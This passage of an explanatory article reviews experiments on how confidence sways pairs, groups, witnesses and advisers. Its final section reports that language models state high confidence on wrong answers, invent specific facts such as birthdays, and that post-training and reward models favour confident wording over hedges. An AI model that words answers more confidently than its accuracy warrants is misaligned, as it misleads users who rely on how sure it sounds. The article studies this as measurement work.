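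In the simplest case, each partner wins a random half of the disagreements, and the pair's accuracy is the average of the two partners' accuracies. Ann and Ben from the previous section, who are right 70% and 60% of the time, would be right 65% of the time together. If Ann were right 90% of the time, the pair would be right 75% of the time, so giving Ben an equal say would make their joint decisions 15 percentage points less accurate than hers alone.

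Bahrami says in Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) that people who live together, for example, are likely to give each other's views equal weight when they choose utility suppliers and divide the bills, even if one is far better with money. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may weigh views equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult decision. Either motive could lead people to share influence equally even when they know who is better.

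The finding may be compatible with the experiment in which partners learned the answers but could not talk. Those pairs did about as well as their better member, as they would if feedback had taught them whom to follow. But if the partners were about equally good, as in the first experiment, they would have done almost as well by splitting their disagreements evenly, so equality bias would have been very hard to detect.

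### How partners' confidence converges

Partners may also unintentionally hide a difference in competence from each other. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Bang and colleagues. Two people answered separately and rated their confidence. Each then saw the other's answer and rating on a screen, and a computer took the more confident person's answer as the joint decision. Partners' ratings became more similar than those of people who worked alone, an effect Bang and colleagues call confidence matching.

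Matching confidence is useful when partners are equally good. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* points out that the same statement of confidence can mean different things from different people. Without some adjustment, a person who habitually says "90%" would win most disagreements with an equally good partner who usually says "70%". Koriat removed the effect of such habits by rescaling the ratings, and partners who match their confidence make a similar adjustment themselves.

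Matching each other's confidence removes useful information when partners differ in ability. Suppose one partner is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, and the other is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 60%. They can tell whom to trust by how sure each one sounds. If both drift to an average of 75%, the better partner sounds too unsure and the worse one too sure. Each will then be the surer one on about half of the questions, so following the surer partner gives them an equal say. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Bang's team found that matching helped most when partners had similar ability.

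The computer's rule gave partners a reason to match each other's confidence, since a person with consistently lower ratings would never have influenced the joint decision. But people also match without that incentive. In an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, partners made no joint decision, yet their confidence still converged almost immediately. Blanchard and colleagues also cite evidence that the less confident partner usually raises their confidence by more than the other lowers theirs. If so, matching can make a pair more confident without making it more accurate.

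### Partners who are confident by habit

Blanchard and colleagues ran their own experiment to see how trait confidence, a person's general tendency to feel sure, affects pairs. They gave 1,189 people two reasoning tests and selected some who were habitually more or less confident than average. They formed 105 pairs from this group, in which both partners, one or neither had high trait confidence. Each person first answered general-knowledge questions individually. In one condition, they then answered again. In another, they saw their partner's answer and confidence for five seconds before answering again separately. In the third, they talked and had to agree on an answer. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell between the first and second answers.

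| Pair | Answering again alone | Seeing the partner's answer and confidence | Talking and agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low in confidence | +1.4 | +8.7 | +6.6 |
| One low, one high | −0.4 | +4.6 | +10.3 |
| Both high in confidence | −0.4 | +5.9 | +10.4 |

Mixed pairs gained more than twice as much from talking as from seeing each other's ratings. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the more confident partner may dominate when people can only compare ratings, and that conversation makes that person engage with the other's view. The scores don't show whose answer prevailed, so they can't confirm this. Pairs of two confident people also gained more from talking, so a mismatch in confidence can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps confident people tend to ignore a partner unless the two have to agree on an answer, which only the talking condition required.

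Partners' confidence on a question converged by about 7 points when they saw each other's ratings and by about 6 when they talked. Among pairs who talked, however, those who converged more did not become significantly more accurate. Since talking produced the largest gains in accuracy, people must have gained from something other than matching each other's confidence, such as hearing a good argument.

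We should treat these results with some caution. Blanchard and colleagues dropped 12 of the 22 questions in each test because the accuracy scores were unreliable, and the shorter tests were still not very reliable. Each condition used a different set of questions, and partners always saw each other's ratings in one block of questions before they talked in a later one. The study also had no condition in which partners shared their answers without confidence ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings themselves contributed.

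Earlier studies had different results on which pairs gain the most confidence by working together. Schuldt and colleagues found the largest increase in pairs of people who are usually unsure, while a previous study by Blanchard's team found it in pairs of confident people. In both studies, confidence rose without a matching improvement in accuracy. Like Blanchard's study, the 2026 experiment found the largest increase in pairs of confident people, but only when they talked.

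Ability matters as well. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs working on tasks with a single right answer. Its subtitle lists the ingredients of a good pair as equal parts cognitive ability and confidence, with a pinch of social sensitivity, meaning skill at reading other people's emotions. But the paper also cites an earlier experiment in which working together added more errors for overconfident pairs than for other pairs. Confidence can help a pair only if it gives the partners some indication of who is right.

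### Reading confidence without correcting it

Some of these pairs made mistakes by following the more confident partner, and others ignored competence even after feedback about it. Both results could come from treating "80% sure" as worth the same from any partner. People who do this can still notice who is surer about the question in front of them, as Pulford's students did. But they will not give more weight to the partner who is better in general, and Mahmoodi's participants largely failed to do so.

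The habit of following the more confident partner can't explain everything, since Koriat's talking pairs went against that partner in more than a third of their disagreements. It also isn't always a mistake, since strangers have no track record they can use to correct each other's confidence. Mahmoodi and colleagues come closest to testing whether people make this correction when they can, because they told people how their competence differed. In *Optimally interacting minds*, the partners with the noisy display also had too much influence, but nobody could have known when to discount their opinions.

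Pairs are a poor guide to larger groups. A confident person in a group of five may face four people who disagree, or may persuade two of them and win a majority. Members of a larger group also compete for time to speak, and an unsure person can stay silent. In most of these experiments, each person had to answer before hearing from their partner, so even hesitant people had to commit to an answer. Koriat did combine three people's answers, but a computer picked the surest answer, so the three never had to persuade each other.

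The visual tasks also differ from committee decisions, where one member may know a fact that settles the question or may outrank everyone else. People can't say much about how bright a patch looked for 85 milliseconds, so confidence is nearly all they have to share.

In a larger group, equal weighting can make the group more accurate than its best member. If Ann, who is right 70% of the time, gives Ben an equal say, the two of them are right 65% of the time. If she instead has four partners who are each as accurate as Ben and whose errors are independent, a simple majority vote is right 72% of the time.

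## Experiments on groups that discuss a problem freely

Early studies disagreed about how much a member's confidence matters when a group talks freely. According to Wesson's *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (2005), confident members had more influence on recognition tests and maths puzzles, but not on marketing forecasts or mock jury verdicts.

These tasks differ in whether a member can show the others that an answer is right. Psychologists call a problem demonstrable, or intellective, if someone can prove the answer with words or mathematics that the others accept, and judgmental if the answer depends on opinion or taste. Many questions fall in between. For example, nobody can prove a sales forecast today, but people can check it against next year's figures.

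### Pairs and groups of five

Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, gave people six kinds of multiple-choice questions, from difficult maths to matters of opinion. Each person first answered alone and rated their confidence as a number, then answered again in a pair or a group of five. The table, based on Wesson's account, shows how often groups chose their most confident member's answer.

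| Task | Pairs | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult maths | 88% | 70% |
| Analogies | 72% | 58% |
| Opinions | 67% | 50% |
| All tasks | 72% | 57% |

Chance alone could produce much of the drop in larger groups, so the drop doesn't by itself show that confidence counts for less in them. Suppose any two members have a 44% chance of choosing the same answer, and each group adopts the answer of a random member. If we include groups whose members agreed from the start, pairs would match their surest member 72% of the time and groups of five 55% of the time.

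Cases where the surest member was wrong give better evidence. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, report Zarnoth and Sniezek's counts for pairs solving easy maths problems. Pairs adopted the surer partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong. Zarnoth and Sniezek's statistical analyses also suggested that, in both pairs and larger groups, confidence increased influence by more than its correlation with accuracy could explain.

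Overall, confidence predicted influence best on the demonstrable tasks, where people can prove an answer is right. Someone who has solved a maths problem is usually both right and sure, so part of the apparent effect of confidence is the effect of being right. On Wesson's account, accuracy added most influence on demonstrable tasks, while confidence alone added a fairly constant amount across tasks. Confidence alone would then make up a larger share of a member's influence on matters of opinion, where being right adds less.

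### When someone can prove the answer

Trouche and colleagues argue that confidence matters much less when a group member truly understands the solution. They first tested whether an argument could persuade people without the speaker's manner. Forty-two students in Paris solved three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although 10 cents is the answer that comes to mind. After each puzzle, the students read another participant's reasons for an answer, printed on paper without words such as "obviously" or "I guess".

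Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where students had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one, none changed their minds.

The second experiment tested whether confident people are harder to persuade. It used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

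Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading this argument. The more confident half were no less likely to do so than the less confident half (42% compared with 36%). When Trouche and colleagues changed the question so that the same argument was no longer valid, only 1 of 26 people was persuaded by it. So people were following the argument's logic, not just responding to how it sounded.

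Arguments also won in live discussion. Students in Switzerland solved the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five, and the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In a further experiment, 10-year-olds in France discussed arithmetic problems. One asked how many books are on a shelf if the same book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. (The answer is 76, because adding the two numbers counts that book twice.)

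Across the students' puzzle and two of the children's problems, 26 discussions included at least one member who had already found the right answer. The group adopted that answer in 25 of them. In 12 of the 26, the members with the right answer were on average no more confident than the others, and the group still adopted it in 11. Many of the students also learned from the discussion. Of the 55 whose groups settled on the right answer, 31 then solved two new puzzles of the same kind alone, which they could not have done just by deferring to someone.

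These counts leave out one group of students that rejected the right answer after a member had found it. Its members argued that a widowed person might count as neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues excluded the group because its members understood the puzzle's logic.

The contrast with Zarnoth and Sniezek's maths problems may come from how each study decided who was right. On a multiple-choice test, a person can pick the right answer by luck and have no argument to offer. In their group experiments, Trouche and colleagues counted people as right only if they also gave a sound reason. They chose problems to give arguments the best chance of outweighing confidence, so their results show that this can happen under good conditions but are a poor guide to how often it does.

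### Decisions that leave room for confidence

The children's third problem turned out differently, even though it also had a provable answer. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. Many people say €10, because they think he lost €10 by buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for.

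In 13 discussions of this problem, at least one child had the right answer, but only 8 of the groups adopted it. In four of the 13, the children with the right answer were on average no surer than the others, and only one of those groups adopted it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child could add up the sums correctly but be unable to explain what was wrong with the other way of counting. With so few discussions, this is only a possibility, though Johnson and Torcivia found a similar result with pairs of adults in 1967.

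Laughlin and Ellis, who defined demonstrable problems in 1986, say a proof will persuade a group only if the other members know enough to recognise a correct solution and the person who has it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it. If an engineer has a good proof that her colleagues can't follow, they will have to judge her partly by how sure she sounds. Time was short on Air Florida Flight 90, where the first officer had only the takeoff run to make his case about the gauges.

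Trouche and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson in which people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer often kept it to themselves if they weren't very confident. Their groups then never heard an argument that might have outweighed other members' confidence.

Confident people can sway forecasts, hiring decisions and guesses about unfamiliar quantities in a different way, because nobody can prove the answer during the meeting. Members can still give reasons, and they may believe those reasons decided the matter. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an experiment at a live event in which groups of five made numerical estimates. Averaging the answers of four groups gave better estimates than averaging the individual answers of 1,400 people. When the organisers asked how each group had reached its answer, members endorsed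 sharing arguments above the other explanations, including following the most confident person. But people can't easily tell whether an argument seemed good partly because the speaker sounded confident.

### Overconfidence and status

A confident person may also gain a reputation for competence that lasts beyond a single question. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, tested the theory that overconfidence persists because it earns people status. They studied people who wrongly believed they were better than others, an error Moore and Healy call overplacement.

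In three of their six studies, overconfident people gained higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in groups that lasted longer. The evidence came from both natural settings and experiments. In natural settings, overconfident people may have gained status because they were also sociable or charming, and the experiments help separate the effect of overconfidence from the effect of those traits.

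The fourth study examined how observers mistake overconfidence for ability. It used lens analysis, which compares the behaviours that accompany a hidden trait with those that observers take as signs of it. Overconfident people behaved in a distinctive way that made them look competent. This could happen in a meeting, where people notice who talks most, who answers first and who has the firmest tone. If overconfident people do these things as often as able people do, listeners will have trouble telling them apart.

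High status doesn't by itself show that a group gave someone's wrong answers too much weight. The setting may also have helped overconfident people keep their status. *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, a follow-up to the 2012 studies, notes that participants in those studies were unlikely to discover each other's true abilities.

### Groups that signal by moving

Confident behaviour can sway a group even when nobody speaks. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) seated students in groups of two, three or four around a touchscreen, behind cardboard barriers that hid everything but their arms. The screen showed four striped patches for half a second, one tilted differently from the rest. Each student privately picked a patch and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The students then each dragged a circle towards the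 corners of the screen until all the circles were in the same corner, which became the group's answer.

Groups were more likely to adopt a student's private answer if it was right or if the student was confident. Confidence made less difference in larger groups, especially for students who were wrong. One likely reason is that a confident student in a larger group can be outnumbered. Wesson cites an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley in which people followed advisers who agreed with each other even when those advisers were so unsure that they were practically guessing.

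The students could not see each other's ratings, but they could see how the others moved. Students who moved faster in the first second had more influence, and Coucke and colleagues found no sign that speed mattered less in larger groups. In 34.5% of trials with groups of three, the group settled on an answer that only one student had privately chosen. A lone student can win by moving before the others realise that they agree with each other, or by staying put until the others give in. The second explanation fits the finding that groups of four took longer to decide when fewer members had initially favoured the winning answer.

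The study probably overstates the effect of confidence, because it credited a student with influence whenever the group's answer matched their own. On an easy trial, students are surer and more of them pick the right patch, so the group can choose a confident student's answer without that student persuading anyone. The statistical model accounted for whether the student was right and how accurate they usually were, but not how hard the trial was. Difficulty is a weaker explanation when the confident student was wrong, since the others had less reason to make the same mistake.

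On average, the groups were about 11 percentage points more accurate than their average member but 5 points less accurate than their best one. Only 11 of the 44 groups beat their best member. The students' confidence only modestly predicted who was right, with an average AUC of about 0.6, so a group that followed it closely would still have made many mistakes.

### When the surest members know most

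Whether following confident members helps a group depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy within it. Suppose three people estimate a distance of 1,000 km at 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 km. Their average is off by 200 km. If the group instead gives half the weight to its most confident member and a quarter to each of the others, the error falls to 150 km when that member has the best estimate and rises to 250 km when that member has the worst.

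Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise teamwork*, studied 211 teams that held 969 discussions about questions with numerical answers. The teams did not have to reach a consensus, Silver and Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton, so the researchers could compare the members' average estimates before and after they talked. The results were mixed, and on some questions discussion made the estimates much worse.

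Discussion was more likely to help a team if its more accurate members had started out more confident than the rest. Silver and colleagues call this collective calibration, but it is closer to discrimination, applied across people instead of across one person's answers. A team can therefore have it even if every member is overconfident. The finding fits the idea that teams listen to their most confident members, though teams with high collective calibration may have differed in other ways too.

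If groups mainly use discussion to find out who is surest, a formula that gives more weight to confident answers might do as well. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* used a computer to combine people's private answers this way, and found the result about as accurate as the answers of groups that talked. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the groups reached their answers in the same way. A formula also can't give people a proof, as one student did for the others in Trouche's groups.

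Talking may also help people learn how much they know. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* reports that people's ratings of their own competence usually match their accuracy so poorly that weighting answers by those ratings is less accurate than taking a simple average. After people discussed unrelated problems in groups, their ratings matched their accuracy better, and the weighted averages improved.

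## Experiments on advisers whose past accuracy is known or hidden

In a group discussion, the most confident member may also have the best argument or belong to the majority. To study confidence separately, researchers often use a simpler design with a judge and an adviser. The judge answers a question, sees the adviser's answer and stated confidence, and then makes the final decision. The adviser is often fictional, so the experimenter can make a very confident adviser wrong every time and choose whether the judge sees the adviser's past results.

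When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the advice moved the judge. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, use the standard formula:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a judge guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, the adviser says 180, and the judge settles on 165. The weight of advice is 15/30 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the judge had ignored the adviser and 1 if the judge had fully adopted the advice.

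The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. If their errors are independent and average zero, it is the judge's average squared error divided by the sum of the judge's and the adviser's. The best weight is therefore 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, and 0.8 when the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the judge's. People tend to give advice less than the best weight, so a confident adviser who moves them further may bring them closer to the best answer.

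### Two financial advisers with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely each of 24 stocks was to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme one was overconfident. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the two always predicted the same direction and were right about 18 stocks, but the extreme adviser was 15 percentage points more confident, giving a stock an 80% chance of rising, for example, when the moderate adviser gave it 65%.

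In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. According to a 2001 Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, two thirds would rather have hired that adviser. Students also thought the extreme adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions.

This happened even though the students received feedback about the advisers' performance. One reason may be that overconfidence is hard to notice when judging one prediction at a time. Suppose the moderate adviser had given 75% for every prediction and the extreme one 90%. The moderate adviser would have been perfectly calibrated, since 18 out of 24 is 75%. But the extreme adviser would have been closer to the truth on the 18 stocks they both got right, and further from it on only 6. To notice the overconfidence, a student would have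 had to compare the 90% with the share of all predictions that came true.

The students' preference may have done them little harm. A client who only wanted to know which stocks would rise would have done equally well with either adviser. The difference between the advisers would matter to someone deciding how much to invest, but the students weren't investing anything. Pulford and colleagues note that research of this kind has typically used imaginary decisions with no money at stake.

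### Witnesses caught in an error

A single clear mistake can damage a confident person's credibility more than a long record that is hard to interpret. Elizabeth Tenney and her co-authors showed this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness claimed that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

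Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted being uncertain was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake.

Each version had only about 12 students, but a second experiment with 103 people had a similar result. Participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible.

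Reacting this strongly to one mistake can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a witness is well calibrated, and expects a badly calibrated witness to be right half the time. If one witness claims to be 99% sure and another 60% sure, the listener should expect them to be right 89% and 58% of the time. Then each makes a mistake. A well-calibrated witness would almost never be wrong when 99% sure, so the chance that the first witness is well calibrated falls from 80% to 7%, and the listener should expect that witness's next claim to be right only 54% of the time. The listener should still expect the second witness to be right 58% of the time, since mistakes are common at 60% confidence.

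In two further experiments, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had people choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident, and concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness people believed. They proposed that people assume a speaker's confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence about how the two are related. They use "good calibration" to mean being sure when right and unsure when wrong, which is closer to what we have called discrimination.

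Making this correction seems to take some mental development. In the study *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, 5- and 6-year-olds considered both an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only adults trusted an informant less when the two didn't match.

### When checking takes effort

The witnesses' mistakes were obvious, but Sah and colleagues tested judges who had to look for an adviser's mistakes or couldn't learn about them at all. Judges estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could win more lottery tickets by being accurate. The adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body photographs, gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level for it. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. At each confidence level, some advisers were right every time and others were wrong every time, by 20 to 40 pounds.

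In the first study, 184 judges learned the true weight after each of five photographs. They then saw five more photographs with advice that was always right, but they weren't told how confident the adviser was and got no feedback. Judges weighted this later advice at 0.84 if the adviser had been right before and 0.54 if the adviser had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference.

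In the second study, 377 judges saw five photographs under one of three conditions. Some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| Feedback | Adviser about 95% sure | Adviser about 30% sure | Effect of the adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong |
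| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 if right, 0.79 if wrong |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significant |

With free feedback, the judges' answers depended on the advisers' accuracy, and the difference between sure and unsure advisers was not significant. Without feedback, judges almost completely adopted the sure adviser's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

The weight of 0.53 for advisers who were always wrong looks surprisingly high. This may be partly due to the formula, because Sah and colleagues ignored whether judges moved toward the advice or away from it. In the earlier example, a judge who distrusted the adviser and lowered their estimate from 150 pounds to 140 would get a weight of 0.33, the same as a judge who raised it to 160.

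When feedback cost a ticket, only 44% of judges bought any. Just 35% of judges whose adviser sounded confident bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those whose adviser sounded unsure. Saving the ticket may have been sensible, since a judge could win at most two tickets per photograph and the feedback came too late to help with that photograph. But judges with confident advisers followed the advice more closely, so they had more to lose if it was wrong.

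Bluffing is safer because people check confident advisers less often. Judges bought feedback on about 32% of photographs when the adviser was unsure and 13% when the adviser was sure. In the formula for when exaggeration is worthwhile, *e* is the fraction of wrong claims that are discovered. If discovery depends on such checks, deterring exaggeration requires a penalty about 2.5 times as large for an adviser who sounds sure as for one who sounds unsure.

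Judges who bought feedback gave sure and unsure advisers almost equal weight (0.67 and 0.68), while those who bought none gave them weights of 0.83 and 0.42. We can't tell how much of this difference the feedback caused, because people who chose to pay for it may have been more sceptical to begin with.

People may also think they are being more careful than they are. Judges who never got feedback rated the confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54, while judges who could see that this adviser was right rated it at 4.41. Yet the two groups gave the advice similar weight, 0.89 and 0.84. Sah and colleagues suggest that judges without feedback may have followed the advice because they had little other information.

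### Confidence without a claim

Even when feedback is clear and free, it may not hurt people who show confidence only through their manner. In *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, the follow-up to the 2012 studies of overconfidence and status, the group learned how people had performed, but overconfident people still didn't end up with lower status than those who had judged themselves accurately. This seems to contradict the witness experiments. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suggest that the results differ because of how people expressed their confidence.

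In the first experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a test of reading emotions from faces, knowing that their partner's score would affect their own chance of winning $50. Half read statements from two men who had taken a practice test. One was confident he had beaten the vast majority of people, while the other thought he had probably scored below average. The other half watched videos in which the men only talked about their backgrounds. One spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly.

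Participants then learned that both men had scored below average on the practice test, and chose again. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 201 people and an age-guessing test. The table shows how many chose the confident man.

| Test and type of confidence | Before seeing the scores | After seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, in words | 68% | 40% |
| Emotions, by manner | 69% | 67% |
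| Ages, in words | 59% | 36% |
| Ages, by manner | 69% | 66% |

Their explanation is plausible deniability. If a man says he beat most people, his score can disprove the claim, but if he only leans back and speaks loudly, he has said nothing about his score that could be disproved. When a further experiment clearly tied a person's confident manner to their performance, a poor score hurt them as well. The penalty therefore depends on whether listeners can connect the confidence to a claim that turned out to be wrong.

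In the emotion test, people's desire to work with the man who acted confident fell from 4.12 to 2.82 on a six-point scale, but it also fell for the timid man, from 3.07 to 2.45. In the written version, the cautious man stayed at 3.19, probably because he had predicted his own poor score. People in the video condition had no such prediction to reward. They may also have liked the confident man more, and since both men had done badly, choosing him seemed to have no downside.

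### Advice that states its uncertainty

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether advisers lose influence by admitting that the future is uncertain. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

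An adviser can therefore sound confident about an uncertain forecast. A forecaster who firmly gives a team a 70% chance of winning seems to know the odds, while one who says "I'm not sure, but I think they'll win" seems not to. In Price and Stone's experiment, students preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities. Their result doesn't contradict this, because both advisers gave probabilities and neither claimed to be certain.

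Because people may like an adviser without following the advice, Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 more studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In the football studies, for example, people predicted the total points in a game and then saw a statistical model's best guess of 45. Some also saw the model's estimate of a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

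In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always significant. The result did not depend on whether people had information about the adviser's past performance. A range may be persuasive because it lets people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 70 points can see from the range that the model gives that score a low probability, which a best guess of 45 alone wouldn't show.

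These studies mostly compared forecasts with a range to the same forecasts without one, so they don't show that people would choose an honest adviser over a rival who gives a much narrower range. Gaertig and Simmons cite an earlier study by Radzevick and Moore in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

Some listeners may take moderate confidence as a sign of expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who tended to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Judging them this way is reasonable if they are more confident when they are right, but an adviser could also vary their stated confidence at random. By contrast, Price and Stone found that people who enjoy thinking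 hard were more likely to prefer the extreme adviser.

### When a track record outweighs confidence

People in these experiments generally trusted confident advisers until they had a reason not to, such as a track record they could see and compare with what the adviser had claimed. Price and Stone's students had feedback, but the extreme adviser was right as often as the moderate one and only 15 points more confident. In Sah's experiments, the confident adviser who was always wrong claimed to be about 95% sure, so the mismatch was obvious. The confident men in the videos clearly scored poorly, but they hadn't predicted that they would do well.

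Some advisers' predictions are easier to check than others'. When a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, anyone can see the next day whether it rained. Sah and colleagues point out that the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are often hard to check because they are too vague, depend on too many conditions or take too long to come true. A consultant's confident promise that a merger will "pay off in the long run" may never be clearly proved wrong.

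## Measurements of the confidence that language models state

People could check many of a language model's answers by looking them up, unlike a consultant's promise about the long run. Users seldom check enough answers to know a model's track record, but developers grade models on huge numbers of questions during training. If that grading affects how sure a model's answers sound, users might benefit from it without ever seeing the results, though that depends on what the grading rewards.

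### From predicted text to a confident answer

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. The model gives each possible continuation a probability, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Exaggerated probabilities raise the average penalty. For example, if only two words could come next and one of them does so 70% of the time, a model that gives that word 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.93.

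Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining should leave little overall error in the probabilities a model gives its likelier outputs. If those probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the training penalty.

But a model with calibrated probabilities can still write misleading sentences. Suppose the training documents never mention a certain person's birthday. The model may reasonably spread its probability over all 365 dates, but a written answer usually contains only one. Biographers rarely hedge about birthdays, so the answer will read like a true one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer could change.

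Post-training follows pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers use automated ratings instead of human ones. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

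Post-training can affect internal and stated confidence differently, so researchers measure them separately. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured internal confidence on US medical licensing questions. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. To measure stated confidence, researchers either ask the model for a number or classify the words in its answer.

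A model's stated confidence and its internal probabilities can differ considerably for the same answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model tested typically stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100, whether its answer was right or wrong. The internal probabilities were also high, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. When an answer was wrong, the model had often divided its probability among several options.

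OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that post-training changes calibration. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4's internal confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both penalise misplaced probability in the way described above, but DPO doesn't. However, these results concern internal confidence, so they don't explain why models word their answers confidently.

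### What raters and reward models favour

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied the words that language models use to express confidence. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without RLHF produced more hedges, such as "I think", than expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure". Models with RLHF did the opposite. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to express their confidence on four-option questions, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. The wording was therefore some guide to whether an answer was right, though it was badly calibrated.

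To find out where the preference came from, Zhou and colleagues had an open-source reward model score the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train the model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%).

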